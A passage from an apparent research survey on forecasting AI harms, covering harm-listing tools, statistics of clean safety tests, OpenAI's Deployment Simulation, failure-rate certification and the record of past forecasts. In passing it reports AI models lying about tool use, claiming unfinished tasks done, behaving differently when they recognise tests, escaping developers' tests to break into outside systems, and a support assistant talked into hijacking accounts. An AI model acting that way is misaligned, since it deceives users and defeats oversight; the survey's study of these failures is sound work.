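*Farsight* (2024) describes the most detailed of the early experiments, which tested a tool of the same name. The tool works alongside the window where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It shows reports of related AI incidents and suggests possible uses, people affected and harms. First, 42 Google employees listed harms from an email summariser without help. They then analysed another product with either Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide, and finally listed harms from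 an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on average in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The number hardly changed for those who had used the written guide.

Most participants had begun by asking how the software could fail. Afterward, more of them asked who would use it and for what. This change may matter more than the two or three extra harms, because a mistake in a summary usually does no damage until someone relies on it.

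It is much less clear whether the longer lists were any better. Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the study, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them, and found no significant difference. But the raters barely agreed with each other. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With ratings that noisy, the study could have missed a noticeable difference in quality in either direction.

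Later studies have looked at how to make people care about possible harms and at how teams work together. Nahar and colleagues had 29 practitioners look for harms in their own projects, first without help and then with two stories about possible harm, which were plain for some participants and vivid for others. In one vivid story, software that schedules lift repairs keeps putting off maintenance on a lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. People given vivid stories spent 16.6 minutes on the task and added 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 8.3 minutes and 0.3 categories for those given plain ones.

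Vivid stories get people's attention, but they may not improve people's judgement. The software was designed to write severe and surprising stories, and a harm is often surprising because it is rare.

Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 participants, some with AI help and some without. The teams considered either a chatbot companion or a system for allocating donated kidneys, and five experts rated their ideas. For the chatbot, teams with AI help produced 48% more ideas, but that figure includes benefits and ways to reduce risks. The results for risks alone were more modest:

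| Product | AI help | Risks listed | Average plausibility (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot companion | Yes | 96 | 3.86 |
| Chatbot companion | No | 80 | 3.56 |
| Kidney allocation | Yes | 46 | 3.70 |
| Kidney allocation | No | 42 | 3.65 |

The AI tool was least useful for the kidney system, where a missed risk could be fatal. Its suggestions were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people thought more about long-term and system-wide effects. One participant said that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

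### Stories by people outside the industry

Another approach is to ask the public. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), 156 people in the EU wrote short stories about how generative AI could harm the news within five years. A third were ordinary residents, a third made media content and a third developed technology. The researchers sorted the harms in these stories into 50 types.

Language models now write many of the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) used GPT-4 to write 150 pairs of stories based on those 50 types, with one version set without a given policy and the other with it. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) also gave people stories written by a model and asked who could prevent the harm. It used these instead of human stories, which tend to mix several harms. Single harms are easier to study, but real harms often come mixed, as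 when a fake news report ruins someone's reputation and also makes readers distrust the newspaper it imitates. The human stories may therefore have been more realistic.

### Are longer lists more accurate?

Most of these experiments count the harms on a list or ask people how plausible they sound, but neither method shows whether the list is accurate. Suppose a product goes on to cause five kinds of harm, and a list of 10 possible harms includes three of them while a list of 40 includes four. The longer list has one miss instead of two, but 36 false alarms instead of seven. It may still be better if the extra harm it includes is a death, but if that harm is trivial, the team has wasted a lot of time.

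Tang and colleagues built a tool that matches new products with past incidents that might be relevant. Nobody checked whether the products later caused similar harm, but the tool was tried on products from the 20 months after the data used to build it. It beat a generic method in 85% of comparisons, with a language model deciding which matches were more relevant.

Other researchers have compared lists with harms that really happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) took risks from 64,116 model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and set them against researchers' lists and a public database of incidents. Both developers and researchers had paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, according to a summary by Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*

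Comparing a list of risks with recorded incidents can be misleading if the list was never meant to cover all of them. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications against a large set of incidents. More than a third of the incidents didn't fit the list, but these included cases such as mistaken facial recognition, which don't involve language models.

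Allmendinger and colleagues' check is the best so far because it compares incidents with what the same companies had written beforehand. Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about material risks. For each of 1,901 AI incidents, the researchers checked whether the company involved had disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next report. In half of the cases, it had done neither. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%.

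The matching was generous, since almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Even when the researchers counted a warning about any AI harm as a match, 26% of the incidents had no match. But companies write these reports for investors. Alphabet's engineers may have known what a change to the search algorithm could do to a small newspaper, and its lawyers may have seen no reason to mention it. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they can foresee. It also starts from incidents, so it can count harms that companies failed to warn about, but not warnings about harms that never happened.

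No study seems to have taken a set of products and compared the harms their developers listed before release with what happened afterwards. Under the Code of Practice, a provider's safety margin should take account of the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but hardly anyone has measured that accuracy. A proper test would compare lists written before release with records of the harm each product went on to do, made by people who hadn't seen the lists. The stories that Europeans wrote in 2023 about AI and the news would be a good place to begin, because the five years they cover end in 2028.

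## Estimating how often a failure will occur after release

A developer that knows which failures to look for still has to estimate how often they will happen once people use the system. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million questions will probably pass every test its developer can run, but will give about 1,000 such answers per billion questions.

### What a clean test result means

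Suppose a developer puts n questions to a model and gets no dangerous answers. If the true probability of a dangerous answer is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Drug regulators require it when a side effect did not appear in a medicine's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. For the summariser's 500 clean clinical notes, the rule gives 3/500, or 6 in 1,000,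 which is the cautious assessor's figure.

If a model completes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that would mean up to 300,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. Further testing lowers the limit slowly. Reducing it to three failures in a billion uses would take a billion tests without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how likely a model with a given rate of harm is to get a clean result:

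| True rate of harm | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, that is good evidence that its rate of harm is below 1 in 100, because a model with a higher rate would almost always give at least one. The same result is hardly any evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

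The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. Test writers tend to produce many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will usually refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each family of similar requests and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. The upper bound for a billion uses then rises from 300,000 failures to about a million, though Kaur warns that this use of the corrected number is only a rough approximation.

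Developers don't always publish enough data to make the correction. In the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report what share of those responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to the users who receive them.

A bigger assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If a model summarizes ten thousand office meetings without an error, that puts no upper limit on its error rate in a dental clinic. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The test prompts are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, so this difference isn't necessarily a flaw. But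 Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so outsiders can't tell how good the imitation is.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

Counting failures ignores how close the other tests came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these small chances of failure to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

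The estimate starts with a question's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model will respond to that question with the unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate this by asking the same question many times, but it is quicker to calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer. For most questions the elicitation probability is tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few questions where it is highest. As people ask more questions, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise.

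Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The conversion is useful because of a result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score often falls in roughly a straight line:

log(share of questions scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

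They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. To forecast the riskiest of n questions, they set the share to 1/n, solve for s and convert the score back into a probability. In this invented example, a developer has tested 1,000 questions:

| Number of questions | Probability for the riskiest one | Score | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Test |
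| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the score by 0.69. The developer has probably not seen any dangerous answers, but the forecast is that one of the first 100,000 questions will produce a dangerous answer one in every ten times it is asked.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 questions about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small sample of the questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes and models they tried.

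A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error across all settings was larger still, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more, averaging on a logarithmic scale. Most of these errors must have concerned very small probabilities, where a factor of 1,000 can be the difference between one in a trillion and one in a billion. In a safety test, overestimating a risk is better than underestimating it, and the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

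Most of these forecasts were for one exact harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to measure. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each question and counted those that contained a key piece of information. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether any question would produce such answers in more than half of its samples.

The larger samples in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, but a popular model answers billions of questions. Both samples also came from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when they see what works, and the study didn't test how accurate its forecasts are when they do.

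Newer methods can measure very low probabilities with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily. They sample from this unsafe version and then correct for the alteration, so that an answer the alteration made 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 that the original model will answer a given question harmfully. Five hundred samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

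In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten gets a long answer, and one in ten of those answers is extremely long, then one prompt in 100 gets an extremely long answer. Adding more steps lets them estimate the frequency of rarer events. They measured runaway answers in 12 models this way, sometimes with only 200 evaluations. Because a formula generates their prompts, they recommend using the results to compare models, not to estimate how often users will have the problem.

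### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To estimate what users will actually experience, a developer needs questions from real users, and OpenAI has an enormous number of them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company uses old ChatGPT conversations to test a new model. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

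1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another AI model grade the answers for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers with that misbehaviour is the forecast.
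5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These are six of them, per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
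| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. For example, the simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling in the rate of lying about tools. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

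OpenAI adds that the largest errors can be "roughly 10x larger". The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. If OpenAI had assumed that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2, it would have been off by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler ways of forecasting. One was OpenAI's existing test of new models, which used difficult prompts that had caused trouble before and covered nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three changes of model, there were 13 cases in which one of the nine kinds became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six cases the prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where they had drawn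 no bad answers from any of the models and so did not predict a direction. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

The other simple forecast, that nothing would change from the previous model, was much harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall average score was slightly worse. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers can't use this pattern to choose between the forecasts before release, because they don't yet know which categories will change. But a forecast of no change can never give a warning, so the simulation can be useful as an alarm even when it is no more accurate on average.

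Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and both corrections made the simulation look worse. The results above use the April forecasts. The March forecasts, the only set made entirely before release, did not beat either of the simpler methods by a statistically significant margin. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that the GPT-5.4 predictions were pre-registered.

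Many of the largest errors may be fixable. When the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, some of the rates were still wrong, so the simulation caused those errors, not a change in what users asked. OpenAI had generated the replayed answers with different software from what it uses to serve users, and has since corrected this. The team estimates that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

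True failure rates change over time, and better software won't prevent that. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusts a model's instructions after release. A forecast that is right in the first month may therefore be wrong by the third.

Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, so test results can be a poor guide to real use. Replaying conversations largely avoids this problem. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of replayed conversations to be tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of conventional tests.

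Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent reads and changes files, so the new model needs the same files to work on, and running it on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI tried using another language model to simulate the tools, drawing on records of about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past tool results, a model used to tell real sessions from simulated ones was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

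### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay its users' private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to share them in return for free use of OpenAI's models.

Sheahan and Carroll, both of OpenAI, had five of the company's models replay about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the true rates for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of eleven of the true rate. In a similar comparison covering three of the models, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models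 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The old conversations were a poor guide to newer uses. For six kinds of misbehaviour linked to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because about two-thirds of the conversations contained no more than two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting. A model's private reasoning also helps a grader recognise deception, but outsiders usually can't read it. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from 3.6 times to 4.0 times.

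A regulator could use this version to check a company's forecasts without asking for anyone's private messages. With errors of this size, the regulator could catch a forecast that was far too optimistic but couldn't tell whether a rate was 10 or 20 in 100,000.

### What a replay leaves out

Deployment Simulation assumes that the next users will ask roughly what the last ones asked. If no dentist used the summariser last year, and its maker replayed that year's recordings with a new version of the program, the replay would contain no dental consultations. Similarly, when a company first lets its chatbot send emails, its old conversations don't show what people will ask it to send.

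OpenAI's data also lacked some existing uses, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from other companies' products built on OpenAI's models. The sample therefore excludes a recruiter who uploads 40 CVs to ChatGPT and a CV-ranking service that runs on GPT-5.4.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure slightly rarer than that could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. The company continues to rely on red-teaming and other targeted tests for these rarer failures.

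The simulation also can't forecast harms that build up over months, because it regenerates one answer and stops. It doesn't show how the user would have replied or how six months of such answers would affect them. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were about faults in individual answers. For example, the emotional reliance category counts answers that encourage people to depend on the chatbot, but a person could become dependent on a chatbot that never encourages it.

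Other harms happen outside the conversation. A ranking of five job applicants may look reasonable on its own, and the unfairness may show only when somebody compares thousands of rankings. A replay can measure how often the new model makes mistakes but not what people do with them, so it gives a rate of misbehaviour, not of harm.

Even so, a replay might well have revealed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, since it appeared in answers to ordinary messages. Someone would still have had to look for it, because none of the 20 categories is specifically for flattery, though one covers answers that reinforce delusions.

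### Certifying a failure rate

An estimated failure rate is of limited use to a regulator that hasn't decided what rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a scheme modeled on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The regulator would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the system must handle. The developer would then test the system and calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. The system would pass if that bound was no higher than the regulator's maximum.

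The test starts from an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. The tester makes many slightly altered copies, perhaps with added glare, and records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely for each one. If these figures follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, the tester can use the curve to calculate how often such an alteration would cause a mistake. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results, and adds a margin for sampling error. The test does not require access to the system's internal workings.

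That margin makes the strictest standards impractical. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic emergency brake and borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a sample of

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

where t is the margin and 1 − α is the level of confidence. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 70 years. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and didn't certify a real one. They also acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. For more ordinary failures the numbers are manageable. If the limit was 1% and the system made mistakes 0.5% of the time, about 92,000 photographs would be enough.

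Levy and Perl ask the authority to specify only the acceptable probability and the range of inputs, but in practice it would have to settle more than that. Here is what it might need to decide for the brake and for a program that ranks CVs:

| Decision | Emergency brake | CV ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a failure | Not recognising a pedestrian | Ranking a good applicant too low, if people can agree on who was good |
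| The acceptable probability | One in a billion per hour of driving | No accepted figure, whether per applicant or per vacancy |
| The range of inputs | Glare, a scratched lens, sensor noise | Odd layouts, spelling mistakes, foreign qualifications |
| How common each condition is | Hours spent driving into low sun | Varies with the employer and the job |
| When to test again | After a major update or a change in conditions | After a major update or a move into a new kind of job |

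The scheme suits the brake much better. It also doesn't cover fairness, so a CV program could earn a certificate and still discriminate. It excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range. For language models, the confidence figures often don't follow a bell curve, and without one the method can't provide the formal guarantee that a certificate needs. Its estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth in one experiment with typing errors.

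The scheme's strength is that it would require a public decision about how much failure is acceptable. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate for the sake of getting around. Anyone who doubted a certificate could repeat the test against the same published figures, which nobody can do with a provider's own statement that the remaining risk is "acceptable". Levy and Perl found no major jurisdiction that had set such a figure for high-risk AI. Legislators may be reluctant to say publicly how many good applicants a hiring program is allowed to wrongly reject.

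## How forecasts of AI harm have turned out

OpenAI can check a forecast from Deployment Simulation within weeks of a release. Forecasts of how people will misuse AI, and how much damage will follow, take years to check, and most are too vague to score precisely. A precise forecast names an event, a deadline and a probability. Once the deadline has passed, anyone can calculate its Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

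The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Most of the famous warnings about AI came without a probability, and many came without a deadline, so they can't be scored this way. A reviewer can still sort them into hits, where the harm occurred, and false alarms, where it didn't, and look for misses, the harms that nobody forecast. But this takes judgement, and the reviewer already knows how things turned out.

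### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early forecast of deliberate harm from AI. The 26 researchers considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, so the forecast runs to about 2023. They expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, make some new ones possible, and help attackers choose their victims and hide their identity.

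Their argument about phishing shows how they reasoned. A criminal can send the same crude message to a million people, or research a few victims and write to each one posing as a friend or colleague. The tailored messages work better but take skilled labour. If AI did the research and the writing, criminals could send tailored messages in bulk, even in languages they don't speak.

The kind of crime forecast has since occurred. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware. A few months later, the company banned romance scammers and people posing as law firms and US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). These cases match the forecast, but they don't show how much AI contributed to the crimes, because the criminals also used other tools and nobody has established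 how many victims they would have had without ChatGPT.

The forecast by Brundage and colleagues would have been hard to prove wrong. They gave no probabilities and wrote that their scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". They said some might prove impossible within five years, and others might be possible but never happen. This was honest, but a list of about 20 kinds of attack with no probabilities will probably include some that happen, and it can't be clearly wrong. In one of their stories, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb kills a finance minister. No such attack seems to have happened, but that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

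Brundage and colleagues cited one number, from a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, where 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. That is a share of respondents, not a probability, so it can't be scored for accuracy either. Brundage and colleagues knew of no documented attack that used AI, but they pointed out that a successful phishing campaign may look the same whether a person or a machine wrote the emails.

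Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted that software would be able to find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them and adapt to the defenders' response. They deliberately considered only people who set out to undermine someone else's security, and left accidents to other researchers. Their forecasts therefore didn't cover one of the most striking early uses of this capability, when models that got out of their developers' tests in 2026 broke into outside systems without anyone intending it.

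Forecasters in 2018 also expected attackers to exploit weaknesses in AI systems themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues describe an incident in April 2026 in which hackers took over Instagram accounts, including one that had belonged to the Obama White House, just by asking Meta's AI support assistant in plain text to link the accounts to new email addresses. The forecasters were right about this kind of harm too, though their examples were more technical, such as a stop sign with a few altered pixels that a self-driving car misreads.

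### What OpenAI feared and what it saw

A year after the malicious use report, OpenAI acted on a similar forecast. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The uses it feared, as quoted in the forum thread *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, were misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", as KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) records. OpenAI gave no dates or probabilities, but withholding the full model implied that the danger was near.

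OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and watched for misuse between releases. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided possible attackers into people with little skill, people who could program moderately well, and well-resourced groups such as those that work for governments. In public forums they saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was doing it. The discussion had died down by May, and they attributed most of it to press coverage of OpenAI's own announcement. They concluded that the less skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but said they couldn't see what governments were doing.

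The difficulty of using GPT-2 seems to explain the lack of harm better than OpenAI's decision to hold the model back. By August the company had released a version half the size of the largest one, and outsiders had built and published a similar model, yet misuse remained minimal. Solaiman and colleagues noted that getting GPT-2 to write convincing messages consistently still took a lot of human supervision. They expected somebody to eventually build an easy interface that unskilled attackers could use, but found it "hard to predict exactly when".

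In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model. OpenAI had focused its rules and detection systems on political disinformation, but much of the misuse took other forms, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

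OpenAI included spam on its 2019 list but underestimated how common it would be. Racist role-play was closer to a harm it had failed to foresee. The wrong emphasis also affected its safeguards. OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because past propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study later showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to believe that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk.

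A program called AkiraBot used a later OpenAI model to write unique spam messages, which it posted on 80,000 websites, and OpenAI didn't notice for four months, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters*. By early 2026, OpenAI had reported cases of everything on its 2019 list.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's most severe short-term risk, and said AI was amplifying them. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote. In August, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that AI-generated misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election" but that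 nobody knew how much (Farid and McIsaac, 2024, *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*). Because that forecast didn't specify the size of the impact, it would be true even if the misinformation deceived only one voter.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had forecast that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. After the elections, they examined 78 deepfakes for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Their main findings, which Schneier quotes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, were that half of the uses of AI weren't deceptive and that people could have made the deceptive content cheaply without AI.

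The most notorious case was a robocall, reaching up to 20,000 people, in which a fake Joe Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, and nobody repeated it on a similar scale. Two of the biggest false stories in the last weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, spread with little use of AI. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed any election results. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that the predicted effects hadn't happened and that traditional sources of influence had mattered far more.

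On this evidence, the warning that deepfakes would appear was correct, but the warning that they would swing elections was a false alarm. The evidence about effects is thin, though. So little data existed that researchers at New York University had to collect their own material from campaigns, as they explain in Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. Studies of this kind could easily miss a small effect in a close local race.

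The warnings may also have prevented some of the harm. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which must have discouraged others. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, deterrence can't be the whole explanation, because someone who was afraid to use AI could have produced much the same lies without it. In their view, the forecasters' mistake was to assume that fakes had been scarce because they were hard to make.

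The warnings may have contributed to a different harm. During the US campaign, a claim that Kamala Harris had faked photographs of a crowd went viral, although the crowd was real and thousands of people had seen it. The Atlantic Council (2024) notes that some observers had foreseen a "liar's dividend", in which public figures dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. People who have heard for months that any picture could be fake probably believe such claims more readily. This is the reverse of Merton's point about public predictions, since the prediction may have helped cause the harm.

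### Two opposite errors about biology

Forecasts about biological weapons have been much easier to score, because the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked for numbers. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. One question was when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve problems with laboratory experiments.

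In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, most experts expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and experts in the subject gave 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question would be about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*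 reports that, across four tests of AI, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts gave 24.6%. The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general caution about technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules across the 38 questions, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

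Experts who underestimated what AI models can do still overestimated how much the models help people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models with some of their safeguards switched off. To succeed, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

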